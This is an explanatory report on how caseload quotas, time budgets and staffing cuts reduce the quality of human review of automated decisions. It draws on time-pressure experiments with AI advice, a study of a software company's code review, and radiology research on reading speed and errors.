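# Caseload quotas, time budgets and staffing cuts in the human review of automated decisions

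## What a reviewer does, and how quotas and staffing set the time for it

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks what a computer system has decided or recommended, usually before it takes effect. The system may have refused an insurance claim, scored a benefit claimant for fraud risk, ranked job applicants or marked a shadow on an X-ray. The system may be a machine-learning model or a few fixed rules. Organisations rely on reviewers to catch the system's mistakes, and in some fields the law requires them to have a reviewer. Reviewers need skill, authority and time to do this, and managers and budget offices generally decide how much time they get.

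Suppose a system recommends stopping a man's housing benefit because his recorded income is too high. The reviewer opens his file and reads the recommendation and the figures behind it. She then looks for evidence the system did not have, such as a letter about a job that ended, scanned into a different database. If she agrees with the recommendation, she confirms it and opens the next file. If she disagrees, she changes the outcome, writes down why, and may have to defend the change to a supervisor. Such a change is called an override, and the override rate is the share of reviewed cases that end in one.

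The middle steps are the easiest to drop. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined employers who use automated recruitment tools. In *Meaningful human involvement*, it reports often seeing signs that hiring managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In an illustrative example, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but he concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as rubber-stamped, which has consequences under the legal standard of meaningful human involvement. In a contrasting example, the recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, and weighs them together with material such as the CV.

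Disagreeing with an automated output takes longer than agreeing, partly because the reviewer has more to write. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on human oversight of AI, splits the work on each item into triage (working out what kind of statement the output makes, and so how to check it), judgment, and response (whatever the institution must do next, such as drafting a reasoned rejection). In a benefits or claims office, a reviewer who agrees has almost no response to write. Some systems widen the gap by design. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends the next enforcement action for officials to consider. According to Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained training material for the tool, officials must give an explanation only when they reject a recommendation. The group's later complaint to the regulator, *Submissions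 to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), lists "design nudges" of this sort among its allegations.

It can be reasonable to ask reviewers to explain why they rejected a system's output, since the people who maintain the system learn from those rejections. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, mentions the practice without criticism in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It also mentions an alternative in which the reviewer records a decision before seeing the system's. This requires the same effort on every case, so it adds minutes even to easy files. Drawing on earlier research, the EDPS says that reviewers need a means of intervening, the relevant information, the authority to override and intentions that fit the role. It adds separately that organisations must give them enough time.

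### The staffing formula

The working time a reviewer has for one case is her time budget. A rule may set it directly, or it may be whatever a quota leaves over. The number of people an office needs follows from it:

reviewers needed = cases per day × minutes per case ÷ usable minutes per reviewer

Courts use the same formula on an annual scale for work that involves no AI. Ostrom, Boyce and colleagues (2023), in *Maine Judge and Clerk's Office Staff Workload Assessment*, asked the state's trial judges to log their working time for four weeks, and 94% took part. The researchers scaled the logged time up to a year and divided it by the number of cases filed, which gave an average of 50 minutes of a judge's time for a criminal case, 553 for a protective custody case and about one for a traffic ticket. They counted a judge's year as 215 days of six hours, or 77,400 minutes, leaving two hours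 of each eight-hour day for meetings, travel and administration. At 50 minutes each, Maine's 35,091 criminal cases a year occupy about 23 judges. For all case types, the researchers estimated a need for 73.1 judicial officers, against 64 positions.

The middle term is the weak point of the formula, because a time log records what people spend on a case, which may be less than the case needs. Only 31% of Maine's District Court judges, 36% of its Superior Court justices and 43% of its family law magistrates said that they regularly had enough time to get their work done, and some wrote their orders at night and at weekends. An office that uses past times in the formula will reproduce past shortages, so Ostrom and colleagues added a survey and a committee review to test whether the measured times were adequate. A Council of Europe study (2020) of such systems in courts also stresses that the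 average time per case is not meant for assessing one judge against another. The average is a planning figure, and it becomes a quota when a manager divides the working day by it and requires everyone to complete the resulting number of cases.

Suppose an office receives 600 automated recommendations a day, and one in ten is wrong. Confirming a correct one takes 6 minutes and overriding a wrong one takes 30, so the average is 8.4 minutes. If each reviewer has 400 usable minutes a day, then by the formula the office needs 600 × 8.4 ÷ 400, or 12.6 reviewers.

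Thirteen would be too few in practice, because cases do not arrive evenly. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks AI output as a single pool of attention with a queue. Waiting time in the model rises with ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. Thirteen reviewers would be busy 97% of the time and fifteen would be busy 84% of the time, so by this formula cases would wait about seven times as long with thirteen. When the queue is long, a sensible reviewer in the model checks fewer outputs and spends less time on each one she checks, because every minute on one file delays all the others. This result is theoretical, with no field data behind it, but it does not depend on reviewers being lazy or careless.

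An office often controls neither of the other terms. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure, which the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting, as Naito notes. A finance ministry or head office may fix the headcount. The formula then runs the other way:

minutes per case = reviewers × usable minutes ÷ cases per day

Naito expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the time available. When the work exceeds this limit, either some items go through without review or each gets a less thorough one. An office whose rules require a person to look at every case must either review cases less thoroughly or let a backlog grow.

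### What a quota does to disagreement

A quota is the number of cases a reviewer must complete in a period. With the same invented times (400 usable minutes, 6 to agree, 30 to override), a reviewer with a quota of Q cases who overrides x of them has to satisfy

30x + 6(Q − x) ≤ 400, and so x ≤ (400 − 6Q) ÷ 24

At 40 cases a day the limit is 6.67, so she can override at most 6. At 60 cases it is 1.67, so she can override at most 1. The limit doesn't depend on how many of the recommendations she reviews are wrong.

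| Quota (cases a day) | Average time budget | Most overrides possible | Highest possible override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 minutes | 11 | 55% |
| 40 | 10 minutes | 6 | 15% |
| 50 | 8 minutes | 4 | 8% |
| 60 | 6.7 minutes | 1 | 1.7% |
| 66 | 6.1 minutes | 0 | 0% |

If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the reviewer with 40 cases meets four errors on an average day and has time to correct them all. With 60 cases, she meets six and has time to correct only one. Cutting her time per case by a third has raised the number of errors she lets through from none to five. The example is optimistic because it assumes that she can tell within 6 minutes which files need 30. In practice, some long examinations end in agreement, and each one leaves time for one fewer override. Some real time budgets are also far smaller. Journalists reported 1.2 seconds per claim at one US health insurer.

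A staffing cut produces the same result without anyone announcing a quota. Fifteen reviewers who share 600 cases have 40 each. If the office cuts five posts and the caseload stays the same, the remaining ten have 60 each, and each can now override one case a day.

A scorecard is a report or dashboard that shows each worker's output to managers and often to the worker. Even without a quota, it can push reviewers to confirm decisions, because one override takes as long as five confirmations. A reviewer who overrides six cases finishes 42 in a day, while a colleague who confirms everything finishes 66. If managers use the scorecard for appraisals, or reviewers believe they do, the careful reviewer has a reason to speed up, and the quickest way is to confirm more decisions.

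An adherence target, a goal for how closely staff decisions must match the system's output, discourages overrides even when reviewers have plenty of time. Not every organisation sets one. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records the Home Office's statement that staff who use IPIC are encouraged to reject recommendations they think inappropriate, and that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". Even if this account is accurate, Privacy International's point about explanations could still hold, because it concerns the effort a rejection takes.

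Staffing cuts often come before the automation that is supposed to justify them. A booked saving is money or posts that an organisation removes from a budget in advance because it expects automation to make them unnecessary. To book one, the organisation has to guess how long the remaining human work will take. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) gives a synthetic example of an organisation with 140 full-time posts. It needs 43.52, 85.32, 89.07 or 168.92 posts under four sets of assumptions about the remaining human work, although the same cases go to the machine each time. In the last case, automation increases the staff it needs.

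The difference in the example comes mainly from the cases that automation leaves to people. A team of 30 handles 100 visits a month at an average of 36 hours each. Automation does most of the work on 82 of them, which still need 3.6 hours of human time each, and leaves 18 exceptions to people. If each exception takes the old average of 36 hours, the team needs 7.86 posts. But the cases a machine cannot handle may well be the ones that always took longest. If each takes 72 hours, and looking after the system takes another 120 hours a month, the team needs 14.26 posts. A manager who cut posts based on the first estimate would remove about 22 when only about 16 were spare. The shortfall would reduce the time budgeted for the hardest cases.

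### Automation bias and the override rate

Reviewers also accept wrong outputs when they have time to check them. Researchers have documented automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, for decades. People follow a computer's recommendation even when it conflicts with their training or with other information in front of them. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI system's suggested classifications. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The EDPS also cites aviation research which found that time pressure can make the bias worse. A reviewer who trusts the system too much and one who has run out of time look the same from outside, because both click "accept". Training may help the first reviewer but does little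 for the second, and a longer time budget may not change the first reviewer's habits.

This makes the override rate hard to interpret. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Clerks could change the result, and early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* showed that they did so in just under 1 case in 100. Evidence other than the rate gives good reason to think that review was failing. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

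An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that helps police assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This would be excellent review if the system were right about 95% of the time and officers changed the other 5%, but poor review if the system were wrong in a fifth of cases. Interpreting the figure requires an independent estimate of how often the system errs, so a low override rate alone does not show that review has failed. The rate is more informative when compared with the maximum that the workload allows. An override rate of 1% means little where reviewers had time to override half their cases, and rather more where they had time to override only 1.7%.

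Organisations can also misread a fall in the override rate. In the invented office, 60 of the 600 daily recommendations are wrong. Fifteen reviewers have time to catch all of them, and the logged override rate is 10%. After the cut to ten reviewers, the office can log at most 10 overrides a day, a rate below 2%. A manager who looks only at the log might conclude that the software has improved. Naito makes the general point that an institution learns from the errors its reviewers detect, and that the errors they miss do not appear in its records.

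Airport security uses Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model, to insert fake threat items into X-ray images of baggage at unpredictable intervals. The airport knows where every planted item is, so it can count how many its screeners miss. A claims or benefits office could do the same with recommendations it knows to be wrong. The test alone would not show whether a reviewer missed an error because they trusted the system or because they were rushed, but an office could run it at two different caseloads and compare the results.

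## Experiments and a field study of people checking AI output under time pressure

The quota arithmetic shows how many overrides a reviewer has time for, but not how people behave as their time shrinks. They might work faster and catch as many errors as before, or start accepting whatever the system recommends. Researchers have tested this in short experiments in which volunteers answer questions with automated advice, some of it wrong, and varying amounts of time. The usual measure is overreliance, which is how often participants accept the wrong advice. It needs a second measure alongside it, because a person who rejected all advice would never accept a wrong answer but would be a useless reviewer.

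### Hurried people accept more wrong advice

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked 316 people to act as doctors for sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines, and participants had to pick the medicine that treated the most symptoms. The researchers set the AI to recommend the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Everyone worked for 20 minutes, and some participants saw no clock. The others saw a timer for the whole session and a second timer that allowed a "recommended" 60 seconds per puzzle. The second timer turned red when the time ran out, but participants could take longer.

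| Group | Seconds per puzzle | Average score (best medicine = 1, inferior = 0.5) | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, no clock | 86 | 0.66 | – |
| No advice, clock | 44 | 0.51 | – |
| Advice shown first, no clock | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| Advice shown first, clock | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Advice shown after own answer, no clock | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| Advice shown after own answer, clock | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

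When the advice was on screen from the start, time pressure nearly halved the time participants spent on each puzzle and lowered their accuracy by only three points. It also raised the share of wrong or inferior recommendations they accepted from 41% to 59%. A manager looking at average accuracy would miss most of this increase, because most of the recommendations were right and participants lost nothing by accepting those quickly.

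The advice helped people in a hurry, who scored 0.74 with it and 0.51 without it. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the advice first gives the best trade-off between accuracy and time when people are under pressure. That conclusion is sensible if the aim is to get decent decisions quickly, but not if the organisation has put a person there to catch the system's mistakes.

More time seems to have the opposite effect, provided people know enough to see the mistake. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, trained 47 online workers to predict from a student's record whether the student would pass a course. The workers then judged 36 students, with an AI prediction on screen and 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, but its predictions in the test were right only 58% of the time. In eight cases the researchers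 reversed a correct prediction, so that a trained participant had a fair chance of noticing the error. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

On the other 28 cases, participants disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time however long they had, so more time helped only where they already had the relevant knowledge. The reported accuracy implies that the AI was wrong on about seven of those 28 cases, so participants must have accepted most of these errors even with 25 seconds.

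The experiment was small, and the interval estimate for the effect of time only just excludes zero. Participants also could not move on until their allotted time ran out, so they saved no time by deciding quickly, whereas a reviewer in an office with a quota who finishes early gets to the next file sooner.

### When hurry makes people ignore the advice

By contrast, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that participants with less time for their final choice were less likely to follow the AI. Participants did spatial reasoning and counting tasks, giving their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and making a final choice. The researchers limited the time for each stage separately, and the effect of shortening the first stage depended on the task.

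Both results make sense if people in a hurry stay with the answer already in place. Psychologists call such a starting point an anchor. Adjusting away from it takes effort, and people stop sooner when time is short. For participants in the experiment by Cao and colleagues, the anchor was their own first answer. For the alien doctors who saw the advice first, it was the AI's. This explanation is inferred from different tasks, and one row of the table fits it less well, since participants who answered first also accepted somewhat more bad advice under a time limit. That limit covered both stages, so the experiment cannot separate its effects on each. If the explanation is right, it matters for offices where the recommendation is already on the file when the reviewer opens it, because the anchor is then the system's answer.

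The alien puzzles also give a rough estimate of the extra time needed when reviewers record a decision before seeing the system's, an arrangement the EDPS mentions. Under time pressure, participants who answered first took 55 seconds instead of 41, about a third longer, and accepted 44% of the bad advice instead of 59%.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) describes an experiment on a task from pathology practice, in which participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images with AI advice. Their average agreement with the AI, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, while their confidence hardly changed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports nearly identical figures for 28 participants, 0.48 and 0.54, and the difference is statistically significant. The two papers probably report the same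 experiment, so they should count as one result. The increase is modest, and the scale does not show whether participants moved towards good or bad advice.

More time can also make people reject AI advice that was right. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on whether people rely on AI differently when more depends on the decision, longer deliberation was associated with rejecting both wrong and right advice more often. Participants chose how long to think, so hard questions may partly explain both results. In *Under Pressure*, a student thesis at Utrecht University, participants with enough time tended to resist low-quality AI advice. Time pressure weakened that resistance but did not make participants rely more on high-quality advice.

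How much this matters depends on how often the system errs. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, and extra time raises the share of errors that reviewers reject by 19 points (the gain in Rastogi's reversed cases), they catch 1.9 more errors in every 100 files. That gain would disappear if the share of correct recommendations they reject also rose by 2.1 points. This calculation treats accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a correct one as equally harmful, which they rarely are, and a wrong rejection may do little harm if a supervisor reviews it. Still, any claim that longer time budgets improve decisions needs the change in both rejection rates, and most of these experiments report only one.

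Some researchers already assume that people rely more on AI when they are short of time. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a new measure of reliance on AI and validates it by giving 20 people one hour for a programming task and another 20 four hours, with the one-hour group expected to rely on AI more. Because the validation depends on that assumption, the study is not independent evidence for the effect, and the findings of Cao and colleagues are a reason not to take the direction of the effect for granted.

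### More time does not remove the anchor

Rastogi and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 479 people and the same student records. This time the AI had seven facts about each student and the participants had ten, so they had information the AI lacked. One group judged the students without any AI prediction and had 25 seconds per student. Four other groups saw the AI's prediction and had an average of 17.5 seconds per student. The researchers divided this time evenly for one group and at random for another. They gave the remaining two groups 25 seconds when the AI's confidence in its prediction was low and 10 seconds when it was high, and showed one of these groups the AI's confidence.

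Overall accuracy was between 61.0% and 61.9% in all five groups, but the groups differed on the cases where the AI was both unsure and wrong. People who never saw a prediction got 61.8% of these cases right, while people who saw the wrong prediction and had the same 25 seconds got 37.5% right. Those who also knew that the AI was unsure got 43.8% right, which was the best result of any group with AI but still 18 points below the group without it. So reviewers with an adequate time budget can do worse than people who decide the same cases without AI. Moving minutes from easy files to doubtful ones also appears to help only when reviewers know why they have the extra time.

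Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found much the same with a chatbot. In three experiments, 1,372 participants answered reasoning questions and could consult the chatbot, which hidden instructions made accurate on some questions and faulty on others. They consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, which had no time pressure, their accuracy was 25 points higher than that of people without the chatbot when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In the second, which added time pressure, an accurate chatbot recovered some of the accuracy lost to hurrying, while a faulty one lowered accuracy regardless of time pressure. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. Unlike reviewers, the participants had no duty to check anything, but the first experiment shows that people can accept wrong answers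 even without time pressure.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues suggests that people may keep hurrying after time pressure ends. The 159 participants worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without a clock. When they saw the AI's advice first, they accepted 51% of the bad advice without the clock and 56% with it, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. One reason was that people who had worked a shift with the clock kept up a similar pace after it was removed. If reviewers do the same, lifting a quota would not immediately restore careful review, though a 20-minute session is weak evidence of how people behave over months.

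### What short tasks with lay participants leave out

Swaroop and Rastogi both recruited participants on websites where people do short tasks for small payments. The alien puzzles put every relevant fact on one screen, and agreeing or disagreeing with the AI took a click. The experiments therefore leave out the extra work that makes overrides take longer, which matters under a quota, so they may understate a quota's effect.

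They could also overstate it, because participants had a few minutes of training, no professional duty and no real patient or student to worry about. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that experts may behave like online participants when they use AI advice, but say they do not know whether this holds under time pressure. The next section covers experiments with radiologists, which come closer to professional work.

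Participants in these experiments also saw bad advice more often than someone reviewing a good system would. In the alien puzzles, 40% of the recommendations were wrong or inferior, and in Rastogi's first test 42% were wrong. Laboratory work on visual search suggests that reviewers may be more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. When people look for a target among other items on a screen, they miss a larger share of the targets if targets seldom appear. They seem to get used to answering "nothing there" and stop looking sooner.

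If reading case files works the same way as scanning pictures, reviewers would catch a smaller share of a system's errors as the system improved, even with the same time budget. This is only a plausible extension, because the two tasks are not much alike. Rastogi and colleagues accounted for a related effect by limiting the number of obviously wrong predictions, because they expected participants to stop trusting the AI if they saw too many.

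### A company that doubled its output

Unlike the laboratory experiments, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies professionals doing their own jobs, over 28 months. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company announced that engineers should use AI coding tools to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before someone merges it into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

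The company met its doubling target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The target applied to writing code, and the researchers mention no quota for reviewing it. But total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

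The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that drew a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about 50%, so nearly all of the decline was in reviews with comments. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout but roughly doubled their approvals without a comment, so the additional work went into confirmations, as in the quota arithmetic.

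Code review software partly made up for the fall in human review, as the share of pull requests it covered rose from 19% to 84%. Late in the period, the company began to route some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so some of the fall was due to company policy rather than reviewers giving up.

The changes that still got a commented human review waited longer. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times across the company recovered only because more work bypassed careful human review. The company had unchecked items, thinner reviews and a backlog, which are the three outcomes that follow from Naito's inequality.

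### What flat merge and revert rates can show

Despite this, the usual signs of trouble did not appear. AI-written pull requests were about as likely to be merged as others, and the overall merge rate fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before. The study cannot show whether the lost human review had not been catching much, the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or more defects got through and had not yet been found.

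The merge rate is the weakest of the measures because it records the outcome of the review process, which had itself changed. Reviewers who approved everything would produce a very high merge rate. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge, but someone has to notice a problem, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. With fewer people reading the code, fewer problems may be noticed. The share of changes reverted also falls when the number of harmless changes rises, even if the number of harmful ones stays the same.

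The data on bug fixes are harder to interpret. Using their model, the researchers estimate that at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they cannot say whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones in AI-written code. They did check whether developers returned to the same repository with a fix within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-written change. Developers did so more often than after other changes, but they also returned with new features more often, by almost the same margin. This is evidence against a wave of quick repairs, though the check would miss defects that a different developer fixed or that surfaced after 14 days.

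The records also don't show how long anyone spent reading. A reviewer who approved silently may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, and the time budget per pull request can only be inferred from the doubled load. The study had no comparison company, developers chose when and how much to use AI, and the firm had unusually generous AI budgets. He and colleagues claim only that they found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, and they acknowledge that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or harder-to-maintain code.

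Their result is even less reassuring for an office that makes decisions about people. Developers often discover faulty code when a program fails, and any later developer can undo it, but an office may learn that it wrongly refused a benefit only if the claimant understands the mistake and appeals.

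## Radiology: reading speed and missed findings

Radiologists interpret X-rays, CT scans (stacks of cross-sectional X-ray images) and MRI scans, and write reports that other doctors act on. Unlike the volunteers in the alien puzzles, they are trained professionals with real patients, and their software often records how long they looked. Most of the older studies involve no AI, so they measure how a shorter time budget affects radiologists' own reading, apart from any question of trust in a machine.

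*Time Is Money* timed 329 CT reports and found that they took an average of 16 minutes each. Abdominal scans took 15.8 minutes, head scans 14.9 and scans of patients with multiple injuries 32.2. In the United States, employers often measure a radiologist's output in relative value units, which weight each examination by the work it involves. In a 2022 review in *Radiology*, summarised by AuntMinnie, Waite and colleagues calculated that a radiologist with typical private-practice output who read only abdominal CT scans would need to read about 34 a day. A seven-hour day leaves 12 minutes for each, or just under 10 after 90 minutes of phone calls, consultations and breaks. At 15.8 minutes each, 34 scans would take about nine hours. The figures come from different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that typical private-practice output leaves less time per scan than some radiologists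 take.

### Five radiologists at double speed

In 2015, Sokolovskaya and colleagues at a New Jersey hospital published a pilot study of how reading faster affects radiologists' error rates. According to Health Imaging, five experienced radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal pace, then another 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 cases (10%) to 16 in 60 (27%), and four of the five radiologists did worse at the faster speed. The increase in major misses was statistically significant (P = .032), meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time.

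The sample was very small, with only five radiologists, and all of them read the fast set second. The statistical test treated the 60 readings as independent, although each radiologist supplied 12. The 10% rate of major misses at normal speed is well above the everyday error rate of about 4% that the American College of Radiology's ACR Bulletin (2020) gives for the profession. The cases were probably harder than average, or the marking stricter. Sokolovskaya and colleagues asked for a larger study with a more typical mix of cases.

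The pilot is still the most relevant study for judging a quota, because it compared radiologists reading faster than normal with the same radiologists reading at their normal pace. A manager who raises a quota also makes the same people read faster, rather than replacing them with naturally quick readers.

The harm from hurrying probably depends on the kind of image. According to *Computed tomographic colonography*, a paper on reading CT scans of the colon, radiologists can read plain X-rays quickly with relatively little loss, but reading faster commonly does harm on CT. Waite and colleagues cite laboratory work in which radiologists missed more cancers on chest X-rays with one second or less than with at least four seconds, but did about as well with four seconds as with unlimited time. Extra time on a simple image doesn't help beyond some point, and a quota that counts all files equally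 doesn't reflect where that point lies.

### Errors on busy days

Studies of real errors have much larger samples, but their results are harder to interpret. Ivanovic and colleagues at the Medical College of Wisconsin analysed 654 neuroradiology reports (on scans of the brain and spine) that contained diagnostic errors. The main result, reported in Murphy's *Experts call for guidelines limiting interpretations during busy shifts*, was that radiologists read an average of 46.58 examinations on shifts with an error and 34.09 on shifts without one. About 84% of the errors were perceptual, meaning the radiologist did not see the finding, and 91% were clinically significant.

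Some of this gap would appear even if busy radiologists were as accurate as rested ones. If every examination carries the same small chance of a recorded error, a shift with 50 examinations is about twice as likely to contain an error as a shift with 25, so long shifts will be over-represented among the shifts with errors. If errors are rare, the average volume of those shifts will exceed the overall average by σ² ÷ m, where m is the average number of examinations per shift and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much that number varies between shifts. To produce the whole gap of 12.5 examinations from an average of 34, σ would have to be about 21. That is a wide spread, so this effect may well explain only part of the gap, but the two averages alone are not enough to determine how much.

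An earlier study by the same group largely avoids this problem because it compared examinations with and without errors, and both kinds are more likely to come from long shifts. Yee, in *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*, reports odds ratios of 1.27 for higher shift volume, 1.69 for weekend work and 1.18 for longer interpretation time. An odds ratio above 1 means errors were more common when the factor was present or greater.

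The figure for interpretation time points the opposite way from the pilot study, since radiologists had spent longer on the scans they got wrong. This is most likely because difficult scans both take longer and produce more mistakes, so the figure does not show that faster reading would reduce errors. Yee's article reverses the relationship, describing errors as leading to longer readings and busier shifts. The journal's announcement, reproduced in Medical Xpress' *Diagnostic errors in neuroradiology* (2023), reports only an association, which is all that past records can support.

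To account for differences between radiologists, Kasalak and colleagues in Groningen compared each one's workload with his or her own average. They studied 49 CT reports to which someone had later added a note describing an error. Allegretto, in *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?*, reports that workload on the days of those errors averaged 121% of the radiologist's norm. In 15 of the 49 cases it was below the norm, so overload cannot explain all the errors. Here too, busy days would have more errors even at a constant error rate, because radiologists write more reports on them. If a radiologist's daily output had a standard deviation of 46% of its average, error days would average 121% of the norm without any loss of accuracy.

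Other differences between radiologists and shifts complicate all these studies. Specialists read faster and make fewer mistakes than trainees, so a comparison of fast and slow readers partly compares experience. Weekend shifts may have different patients, fewer colleagues to consult and more interruptions. Error databases also contain only the errors that somebody found, so a department with no time for second looks may record fewer errors in its busiest months, which would hide the effect of overload. The developers' revert rate in the software company had a similar weakness.

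A study at a London teaching hospital tried to isolate the effect of speed by comparing the time taken on scans with errors and on control scans. Speed played a smaller part than other human and technical factors, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020). This is some evidence against assuming that quick reports are bad, although difficult scans could again hide a real effect of hurrying.

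### The case against workload limits

Some of the radiologists who know this research best oppose limits based on it. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that Muroff and Berlin reviewed the research for the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in 2019 and found no credible connection between speed and accuracy. They pointed out that many studies tested a handful of radiologists on a few scans, and that fatigue, distractions and the length of the working day are difficult to account for. Those who see no conflict between speed and accuracy argue that radiologists read fastest and best when they read scans in their specialty. Muroff and Berlin expected accuracy to vary among both fast and slow readers.

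Muroff and Berlin went on to conclude that speed does not influence accuracy, which weak studies cannot establish. Their argument also concerns differences between radiologists. Even if they are right that a radiologist who needs 8 minutes for a scan can be as accurate as a colleague who needs 16, both may miss more if a department halves their time, and that is the effect that matters for quotas.

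In a more careful 2022 review, Waite and colleagues, who included Berlin, accept that heavier workloads, faster reading and longer shifts will almost certainly reduce accuracy at some point, but argue that nobody knows where that point is. Some cancers are obvious in a quarter of a second and readers miss others even with unlimited time, so any minimum reading time would be too long for some images and too short for others. Reading more slowly than comes naturally might even add errors. In one study, the findings that trainees reported late in their search of an image were more likely to be false alarms than real abnormalities.

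Waite and colleagues also expect limits on reading speed to cause other problems. If radiologists must read fewer scans an hour, they will either work longer days or leave scans unread, and the delay may harm patients. As a precedent, they cite the 80-hour weekly limit for American trainee doctors, which one of its originators later admitted had come from informal reasoning on his porch. Trainees slept better and felt less tired under the limit, but a meta-analysis found no uniform benefit to patient safety. Waite and colleagues conclude that rules without a scientific basis could do more harm than no rules, though they allow that regulation may eventually be necessary. They propose first measuring how each radiologist's accuracy changes with reading speed.

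The review's objection to any particular number is strong, and it applies equally to the numbers radiologists work to now, which come from fees, staffing and the volume of scans that other doctors order. Nobody tested whether 34 abdominal scans a day was safe before it became normal. The review is a stronger argument for experiments than for leaving workloads as they are, particularly since the one small experiment that made a direct comparison found harm.

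Workload is also hard to measure. *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training*, which covers the European Union, reports that hospitals calculate it in widely different ways, often to make their own workload or income look as large as possible. Murphy reports that the Wisconsin department was considering a maximum of 40 neuroradiology examinations a day once it was fully staffed. A limit like this does not distinguish a routine head scan from a complicated one, but it is easy to check, and laboratories that screen cervical smears already have legal limits of this type. Kasalak's method would instead warn radiologists who exceeded their own average. It allows for individual pace, but would give no warning to someone whose normal day was already too busy.

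### Lawsuits over fast reading

Courts have begun to consider reading times before better research is available. In a South Florida case described in the ACR Bulletin, a 64-year-old man on blood thinners hit his head on a filing cabinet. The radiologist reported scalp bruising but allegedly missed bleeding beneath the skull, and the man later died. His family's lawyer obtained keystroke records showing that the radiologist had spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on 691 images, or about half a second on each. The parties settled for $2 million.

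The ACR Bulletin objects that time per image is a misleading measure, because radiologists scroll through a scan as if watching a film, looking for anything that stands out, and many of the images show the same anatomy from another angle. The American College of Radiology sets no minimum reading time. Waite and colleagues add that a normal American workload allows only 0.86 seconds per image, so reading an image in less than a second cannot in itself be negligent. By their figure, though, the Florida radiologist spent about a third less time per image than this workload allows. The case never reached a jury, so it did not settle whether that was too fast.

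A Georgia jury considered a radiologist's reading speed in March 2025. A 74-year-old man had fallen down the stairs, and a radiologist working overnight from Thailand read his scans for the hospital. An emergency doctor then removed the man's neck brace, and the man became quadriplegic. According to Radiology Business' *Criticisms over teleradiologist's quick CT read convince jury*, the records showed that the radiologist had read two of the scans in about five minutes. The family's lawyers compared this with a New Zealand study in which the same two readings took an average radiologist more than 15 minutes. The defence argued that the hospital radiologist who later described abnormalities already knew how badly the patient had fared. The jury awarded $15.5 million, but it also heard other points, including the difference between the two radiologists' reports (Carey, *Teleradiology misread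 lawsuit results in over $15M jury award*), so the award cannot be attributed to reading time alone.

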